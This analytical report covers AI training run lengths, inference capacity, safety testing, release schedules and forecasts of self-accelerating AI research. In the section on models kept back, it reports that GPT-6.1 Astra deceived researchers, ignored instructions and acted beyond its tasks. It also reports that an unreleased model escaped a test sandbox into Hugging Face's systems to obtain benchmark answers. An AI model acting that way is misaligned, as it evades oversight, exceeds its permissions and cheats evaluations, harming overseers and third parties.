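A developer with eight months left should wait three months for a chip twice as good, but not five. Emberson and Edelman don't expect such jumps in chip quality to change their conclusion substantially, and Sevilla and colleagues thought they might change the best run length by a few months.

Newer chips can shorten a particular run a lot. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), GB200s processed about three times as many tokens per second as H100s on two large models. Arcee's Lucas Atkins told VentureBeat that the company's 33-day run on Blackwell chips would have taken two to three months on the previous generation, "and by that point, we're in a completely new generation of models". His reasoning is very close to Epoch AI's argument. But Arcee's budget determined the length of the run, not a calculation of the best length. The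 company says the money it had set aside paid for just over 30 days on 2,048 chips.

Sevilla and colleagues say their theory doesn't apply to a developer that rents a small share of the available chips. Such a developer should wait as long as possible, then train briefly on many chips just before its deadline. Batch size and communication limit how many chips it can use at once.

### Improving a run that has already started

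A run could stay competitive for longer if developers could add new methods during training. OpenAI did this in 2018 and 2019 with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process, which the team called surgery. When they changed the network, its inputs or the rules of the game, they converted the old weights into a new model that played equally well, and continued training from there.

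OpenAI performed more than twenty "surgeries" on OpenAI Five in ten months, about one every two weeks, changing the system without retraining it from scratch. Eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI switched it to a new version of the game, which would have been impossible if training had needed to start over. The run lasted more than 8.6 months but included only 180 days of training, because restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the rest.

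If a developer could add every improvement in methods as soon as it appeared, and only the hardware stayed fixed, the best length for a run would rise from 8.6 months to about 17. Current developers can probably add some improvements during a run, but not all. They can change the data or the learning rate fairly easily, but some choices are very hard to reverse. For example, Arcee couldn't fix its token vocabulary without retraining, and many of OpenAI's attempts at surgery failed.

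Developers can also continue training last year's model, but this saves little time when methods improve quickly. If last year's run took 90 days, a developer with the same budget, chips that offer 1.35 times the performance per dollar and methods that are three times as efficient could train an equally capable model from scratch in 22 days. Continuing the old model saves those 22 days but keeps its old design. At the same rates of improvement, continuing a two-year-old model saves less than six days. If methods improve by only 1.6× a year, Gundlach's estimate, the one-year saving is 42 days, and continuing looks more attractive.

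RL is an important exception, because it adds something the old model never had. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new post-training methods could cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. OpenAI could therefore get a better model by doing more post-training on a smaller one.

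### Competitors and customers

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to avoid a long run. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. According to Epoch AI, a larger pretraining run of several months, followed by post-training, would have taken too much time or too much computing for experiments.

Competitive pressure continued in 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, known internally as Spud, a week after Anthropic launched its latest model (Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026)). A long run also occupies chips that a company could use for something else. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that OpenAI was closing its video app, Sora, partly to free up computing for Spud.

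Commercial pressure is probably the main reason the largest runs have stayed around three months long. By the formula, a developer that trains for three months instead of 8.6 gives up a third of its effective computation. Methods that improve 3× a year make up for that loss in just over four months. A company that is losing customers to a rival may well prefer to release the smaller model now and start another run.

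### What a cap means for growth in computation

Once runs stop getting longer, training computation can grow only through more chips, faster chips or better utilisation. It has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Without the 1.4× a year from longer runs, growth would slow to about 3.6× a year, or 46-fold over three years instead of 125-fold.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates the effect differently, by calculating how much computation each frontier model's hardware could have supplied in one year. That amount grew 3.2× a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), while actual training computation grew 4.8× a year.

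A slowdown isn't inevitable, though. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 17 times as much computation, which is growth of 4.3× a year. Its training run was slightly shorter, and all of the increase came from more and faster chips. This is only one pair of models, from two companies, but it shows that developers can replace longer runs with bigger clusters if they can get the chips.

The supply of chips will make this harder to sustain. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5× a year. Suppose a company's computing power grew at that rate, and it wanted the computing power used in its largest training run to grow 5× a year without making the run longer. The share of its chips used for that run would have to double every year. If the share started at a tenth, it would reach 100% after a little over three years.

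The leading companies are less limited than this, because their computing power is growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. They can keep growing this fast only by taking a growing share of the world's chips.

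Bigger clusters also take longer to plan. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a lab can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. Its best guess was that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. A developer can decide that week to extend a run by a month, but it has to order a cluster ten times the size years in advance.

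## From a finished model to use at scale

A developer can use a new model internally almost as soon as training ends, because the chips that trained it can also run it. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B could have run between 16,000 and 160,000 copies of it at once. Customers usually wait weeks or months longer while the developer tests the model, builds safeguards and finds enough chips to serve them. In 2026, developers also held some models back.

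### How many copies a training cluster can run

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Developers already do this on a large scale during RL to generate rollouts. Loading a frontier model for other work takes minutes, about as long as restarting a training job from a checkpoint.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and inference takes only about 2. At equal utilisation, a cluster can therefore generate three times its training tokens in the time that training took:

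copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 68 days. In another 68 days, the same chips could generate 46.8 trillion tokens, or 0.69 trillion a day. That is 8 million tokens a second, enough to run about 160,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

Training for longer on the same chips doesn't change how many copies of the model they can run, because twice as many tokens take twice as long. The number of copies depends on the cluster's speed and the model's number of active parameters. Microsoft AI's model has far fewer active parameters than Llama, so half as many chips could run seven times as many copies.

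| | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | MAI-Thinking-1's base model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,384 H100 | 8,192 GB200 |
| Tokens generated per day at training utilisation | 0.69 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Copies at 50 tokens per second | 160,000 | 1.2 million |
| Copies at a tenth of that utilisation | 16,000 | 120,000 |

The last row is probably more realistic for long tasks, because memory limits how much text a server can handle at once. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. Llama's weights take up 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which leaves 235. To write each new token, the model uses stored intermediate results for all the earlier ones, which take up about half a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision. The server has room for about 455,000 tokens of text in progress.

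With 160,000 copies on the cluster, each server would run 78 copies, and each copy could hold fewer than 6,000 tokens in context, or about 4,500 words. With 16,000 copies, each could hold nearly 60,000 tokens. The smaller amount is enough for a chatbot answering short questions, but not for an agent working through a large program.

### What the estimate leaves out

A copy can do more or less work than one employee, depending on the task. At 50 tokens a second, it writes about 15 times as fast as a person speaks. It can also work around the clock, so 16,000 copies can work as many hours a day as 48,000 people on eight-hour shifts. But speed and long hours don't help if the copy fails at the task, and OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October.

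The estimate also leaves out the text a copy reads. Reading takes roughly the same 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so an agent that reads ten new tokens for every one it writes needs 11 times the arithmetic of writing alone. But chips can process the tokens of a document together, so some of this reading can use capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

Agents need almost no computation while they wait for a tool to finish, so a cluster with enough memory can run more of them at once than the formula suggests. Monitoring reduces the number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If each copy needs 20% more compute, a cluster that could run 16,000 copies can run about 13,000.

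The biggest omission is that developers have other uses for the chips, such as training the next model. But the largest sites are now much bigger than Llama's cluster. Meta's Prometheus had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in May 2026. At a tenth of Llama's training utilisation, it could run about 740,000 copies of a model the size of Llama, so even a small share of such a site could run a large AI workforce.

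### Work inside the company before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and closely monitors its behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers. OpenAI's researchers can therefore use a model before the company has finished the safeguards for everyone else.

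OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said before GPT-6 Astra's release that it could already take a research paper or an idea for an experiment, run the experiment in the company's own code and report the result (董, *OpenAI押注Astra*, drawing on reporting by *Time*). That work used to take a researcher a week. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

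Internal use isn't always immediate, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in late November that the company had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model. The company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses certain new models to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

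Laws could add more steps at this stage. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's proposal that companies should have to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. An assessment required before internal use delays every later step, but if it is required only before public release, the developer can use the model in the meantime.

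### How long testing takes

Before release, developers test what a model can do, whether it follows instructions and how easily people can misuse it. Most of the computing for these tests can run in parallel. If a test has 500 tasks of up to eight hours each, a developer with enough chips can run them all in eight hours.

Reading the results takes longer. If each of the 500 attempts takes a person an hour to read, ten people need more than six working days. If the developer changes the model to fix a problem, it has to repeat at least some of the tests, because a fix for one kind of behaviour can affect others. Two or three rounds of fixes and tests can easily take a month, even if no single test lasts more than a few days.

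The time developers allow for testing has varied a lot. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI took longer over Astra in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, showed the model to large customers in early August, according to 董. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a threshold in the company's safety policy.

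On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that further tests had confirmed the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first OpenAI model at that level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released it two days later, on 3 September, the date of Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

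OpenAI therefore spent at least two weeks on the cybersecurity question alone, and at least three weeks passed between the customer demonstrations and the release. Outsiders could hardly have predicted the release date. In late August, its executives still declined to estimate it, because the release depended on a new safety review.

Outside testers had to fit into the same schedule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which examined the model's alignment and how well monitors could follow its reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also evaluated the model's alignment. OpenAI published the card on the day it released the model, so these evaluations took place before the release.

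Starting outside tests earlier can save time without making them less thorough. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic, with access to its models similar to that of employees. They can learn the company's tools and begin testing earlier versions before the final model is finished. If two weeks of a three-week test overlap with the end of training, the test adds one week to the schedule instead of three.

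### Classifiers and staged access

A model that passes its safety tests can still help someone commit a crime. Many developers therefore use misuse classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Training a classifier is fast compared with training a frontier model, but the slow part is getting it to stop nearly all dangerous requests without blocking too many harmless ones.

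Dangerous requests are rare, so even a classifier with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of these but also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of 10 million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The developer then has to collect the mistakes, improve the classifier and test it again, while attackers look for phrasings that get past it.

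A more capable model needs a better misuse classifier, since a harmful request that gets past it can do more damage. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models for this reason. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company's classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei tied the end of the pause to better classifiers, so the length of the pause depends on how quickly Anthropic can improve them. The pause is separate from the company's six-week delay to pretraining.

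Staged access lets a developer give a model first to people it trusts. Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class models, which it first had in February 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards and made the models generally available. This let the partners look for weaknesses in important software before attackers had the same tool.

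Amodei said the four-month wait had probably lost Anthropic much of its lead of several months over its competitors. He was defending the company's safety record at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise the loss, but the delay was long by industry standards. It was longer than the pretraining runs of GPT-4 and Grok 3.

The table compares each model's release date with the earliest date it is known to have been working. The gaps are minimums, since a model may have been ready before anyone mentioned it.

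| Model | Known to be working | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models (Anthropic) | February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 3 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By late September 2026 | None | No release |

### Models that developers kept back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the new model sometimes ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

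The improvement and the problem may have been related. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, but the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying after its first attempts fail can finish harder tasks, but it is also more likely to try something it shouldn't.

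*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It "Didn't Quite Meet the Bar"* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, though Beaumont described the decision as a delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, within about two months of the announcement. Rejecting a finished model delays release by much less than a full development cycle if the next model is already under way.

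In November, Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

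Anonymous accounts don't show how large the gap in capability is, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Even so, neither company disputed that such models exist in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The Riemann proof also shows that Anthropic had a very capable model that outsiders couldn't use.

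Some employees of frontier AI companies are debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. The companies could still sell some of the benefits through products for science, mathematics or business, without giving customers the model itself. They could then delay public release indefinitely while starting internal use as early as before. Anyone who judged the state of AI by public models would see less and less of what the companies could do.

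An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where it obtained the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI then froze some research projects, tightened its sandboxes and expanded monitoring.

### Chips and software for serving customers

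A developer that decides to release a model needs enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use it. At a tenth of its training utilisation, Llama's cluster could generate 69 billion tokens a day. If the average chatbot user has the model write 2,000 tokens a day, or about 1,500 words, the cluster could serve about 35 million people. A billion users would need 29 such clusters, or about 475,000 H100s, and more at busy times of day.

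The developer can't get that many chips in the weeks between the end of training and release, so it has to order them before it knows how good the model will be or how many people will want it. If it orders too few, it can limit how much each person uses, charge more, give access to paying customers first or offer a smaller model. A mixture-of-experts model also needs less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, although the servers still need enough memory for all its parameters.

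Chips designed for inference could relieve the shortage. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft will deploy several gigawatts of its Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main inference hardware for its own products. That could leave more GPUs for training. Engineers have questioned Microsoft's figure for tokens per watt, so it isn't clear how much more efficient the chips will be in practice.

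Serving software also has to suit the model and the hardware. Writing an answer depends mostly on memory speed, as in RL, while reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic at once. Some systems therefore use separate groups of chips for the two jobs and send the intermediate results from one to the other.

Llama produces about 5 gigabytes of intermediate results for a 10,000-token prompt, which take a tenth of a second to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Microsoft's latest version, Maia 300, keeps this traffic on a single network. Engineers can usually write and test such software during training, using an earlier model or checkpoint with the same design, so it needn't delay the release. A late change to the model's design or a move to a new kind of chip is more likely to cause a delay.

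### How quickly use grows

Use can grow very fast when a developer adds a new capability to a product that people already have. OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that more than 130 million people used it to make over 700 million images in the first week. Demand exceeded the company's capacity. Altman postponed access for free users, wrote that "our GPUs are melting", and announced temporary limits.

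GPT-5 changed how people used ChatGPT within days. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and it chose automatically when to use a slower reasoning model. Three days later, Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Most of these users didn't have to install anything or know that reasoning models existed.

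Both sets of figures come from OpenAI and concern features that people can try in a few seconds or minutes. A bank that wants an agent to handle its accounts has to connect the agent to internal systems, check its work and satisfy regulators, so businesses can take far longer to adopt a model than the public does.

But far fewer users could use up the available chips if they ran agents. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second all day produces 4.3 million tokens, the same number that 2,160 of the chatbot users in the earlier example would use. If 1% of the 35 million people that Llama's cluster could serve each ran one such agent, the agents would need about 22 times the cluster's entire output.

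## How many days separate capability milestones

A developer can start its next model long before it releases the last one. If each model takes nine months to make and the developer begins a new one every six weeks, it waits nine months for the first release but only six weeks for each one after that. The number of models in progress at any moment is

models in progress = days to make one / days between starts

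Dividing 270 days by 42 days gives between six and seven models, and the developer needs enough chips and staff for all of them.

Most improvements, such as a better optimiser or data filter, can go into whichever run starts next, even if earlier models are still training. But some gains need a finished model, for instance one that writes training data for its successor or does the research behind it. In the six-week example, a model finished on day 270 can first help the run that starts on day 294 and ends on day 564. It therefore takes 294 days to get from one finished model to the next one it helped build, even though releases come every 42 days.

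### Releases from 2025 to December 2026

The table lists the main general releases by three companies. It leaves out most smaller models and limited previews.

| Company | Model | Released | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | – |
| | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
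| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | – |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 133 since GPT-5.5 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59–88 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | – |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
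| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| | First Mythos-class models | June 2026 | 46–75 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | By 16 September 2026 | Up to 107 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | At least 54 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | – |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
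| | Gemini 4 | By 21 November 2026 | Up to 275 |

OpenAI averaged 61 days between releases from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic averaged 69 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. Between late February 2025 and late April 2026, the three companies together released a model from the table every 25 days on average.

Companies rarely disclose whether a release comes from a new pretraining run. GPT-4.5 came from one, while GPT-5, according to Epoch AI, relied more on post-training. Google describes Gemini 3 Pro as a new model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on it, so the second release, 93 days later, needed no new pretraining. A gap of 28 days is too short to pretrain, refine and test a frontier model from scratch, but the developer may have started the later model months before it released the earlier one.

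A new release doesn't always set a new record. Globaia, an organisation that charts AI progress, counts 12 changes in which lab held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index between March 2023 and November 2026, or about one every 111 days.

### How long until AI can do a week's work?

A capability milestone is a stated level of performance on a stated measure, reached on a known date. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

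A model succeeds about half the time overall on tasks as long as its time horizon, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer task is

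days = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)

In April 2026 the doubling time was 129 days, based on models since 2023. At that rate, going from 8-hour tasks (a working day) to 40-hour tasks (a working week) takes 2.3 doublings, or 300 days. This estimate depends heavily on which data the trend is based on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original 2025 paper, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would make the same step take about 495 days. Using the same tasks but only the models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days, and the step would take 383 days.

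*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that changing the set of tasks in January 2026 was enough on its own to cut the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By April the best model's horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. The rise from GPT-5's horizon to 17 hours would imply a doubling every 84 days, but two data points are too few for a reliable estimate.

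Errors in the human task times affect the date of a milestone more than the interval between milestones. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At 129 days per doubling, AI would then reach a 40-hour horizon about five months earlier or later than projected.

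Some doublings of the time horizon may be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so a trend fitted to data from 2023 onward may make later doublings look easier than they are.

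The number of days between milestones also depends on how reliable the model must be. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%. At the April rate, a model would take another 430 days or so to reach 12 hours at 80%. That later date matters more to a company that can't check every result.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities still improve exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trend based on automatically graded tasks can't show when AI will be able to choose good research questions.

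### The same year on other measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models by how they do on the same tests. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, an average rise of 14 points a year.

The recent part of the rise looks much faster. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose 16 points in 392 days, a rate of 5 points every 122 days. Fable 5.2 then added 8 points in 67 days, a rate of 5 points every 42 days. But the faster rate comes from one unusually strong model, which isn't enough to establish a trend, and Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points.

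METR's study of Anthropic, which also covered internal models, gives a longer series. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. At those rates, a ten-point gain took about 243 days before the change and about 126 days after it.

Which model leads also depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three points below Claude Fable 5.1. Of these two subjects, Astra's release was therefore a milestone only in mathematics.

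Percentages bring a different problem. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Suppose someone wants to know when an agent will reach 80%. The answer depends on which quantity grows steadily:

| What stays constant | Time from 41.3% to 80% |
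|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | Just over a year |
| Growth in the odds of success | About 6.5 months |
| Growth in the percentage itself | About 3 months |

The last assumption must fail soon, because a percentage can't exceed 100. The middle figure is the most sensible of the three because it uses odds (successes divided by failures), which have no upper limit, but it is still based on two results. The hardest projects may also need skills that the first 41% of projects didn't.

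*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. If so, claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down only make sense for a particular measure. Dates are more reliable than rates of progress, since anyone can check when a model first scored 41% on a fixed set of projects.

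The largest gap is between benchmark-based estimates and AI's performance on work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from index scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI handled their own research tasks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 650 days at 129 days per doubling. OpenAI's real horizon also grew more slowly than the trend between June and October.

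Researchers' own requests are messier than benchmark tasks and may get harder as the researchers learn what a model can do, so Naam's comparison probably understates progress at a fixed task. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found the same kind of gap when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. For milestones that involve whole jobs, a benchmark trend gives the earliest plausible date.

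### Does retraining limit self-accelerating progress?

If AI can do AI research, each model could help build a better one, which would then do research even faster. In the extreme form, called a software intelligence explosion, better methods alone keep speeding up progress, with no extra chips. One objection is that a developer has to train each new model before it can do any research. If training takes 90 days, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the research goes.

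Tom Davidson answered this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train better models, but they could use some of those gains to shorten training runs instead.

In Davidson's median estimate, the efficiency of methods has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer also has to halve training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. Needing six doublings instead of five makes acceleration take about 20% longer but doesn't stop it. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling of efficiency is enough to double the pace of research, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two, so it matters much more.

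A simple example shows what shorter runs can do. Five generations at 90 days each take 450 days. If each run is 30% shorter than the last, they take

90 + 63 + 44 + 31 + 22 = 250 days

If the series continued forever, it would add up to only 300 days. That can't happen in practice because some work doesn't shrink. If the first 90 days include tests that always take 14 days, five generations take 281 days and no later generation can take less than 14.

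The 250-day schedule also depends on fast research progress. Shortening a run by 30% on the same chips without making the model worse requires methods that are 1.43× as efficient. If efficiency grows 3× a year, it grows only 1.31× in 90 days, so the second run couldn't be that short even if the developer gave up all gains in capability. If it grows 10× a year, the first two cuts are possible, but efficiency grows only 1.32× during the 44-day run, which is too little for the third. Runs can keep shrinking at this rate only if research keeps accelerating or the developer adds chips.

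Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models that start on the day AI takes over all AI research. They assume that methods double in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until capability goes to infinity, a mathematical stand-in for whatever the real limit is.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
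|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the first run takes 100 days and doubles it if the run takes 30. Both increases are far larger than 20% because the spreadsheets start with long runs, while in the simpler argument developers have already shortened them as research sped up. Davidson concluded that an explosion in under ten months was unlikely unless runs had first fallen to a month or less, or developers could make large gains without retraining.

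The second exception may matter more. A developer can give an existing model better tools, make it cheaper to run or train it further with RL, and see gains within days or weeks. Several releases in the table above came too close together for each to have needed a full cycle. The analysis, which Forethought called a rough note, also assumes that a run can always use more chips at once. Retraining seems likely to seriously delay a sudden explosion but only modestly delay gradual acceleration.

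### Will chips and experiments hold the pace down?

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would have to share the available chips. They would also face the limits described earlier, such as the difficulty of dividing up research and the need to test ideas on large models.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that the fast trend would slow that year or the next for a related reason. Developers had been moving computing into RL from a very low base. A company can raise RL's share of its computing from 1% to 10%, and perhaps to more than half, but it can't keep multiplying that share by ten. Once the share stops rising, RL computing can grow only as fast as the company's total computing.

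METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against economists who expected limited computing power to prevent even that much acceleration. But the finding doesn't show that the next doubling will be as easy, and Davidson still finds later bottlenecks plausible. Forethought also looked for data shortages that would stop acceleration and found none convincing.

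Others expect the feedback to keep getting stronger. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Cotra calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

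The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the most detailed version. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all six authors think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
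|---|---|
| Their full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in the quality of AI's research decisions | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

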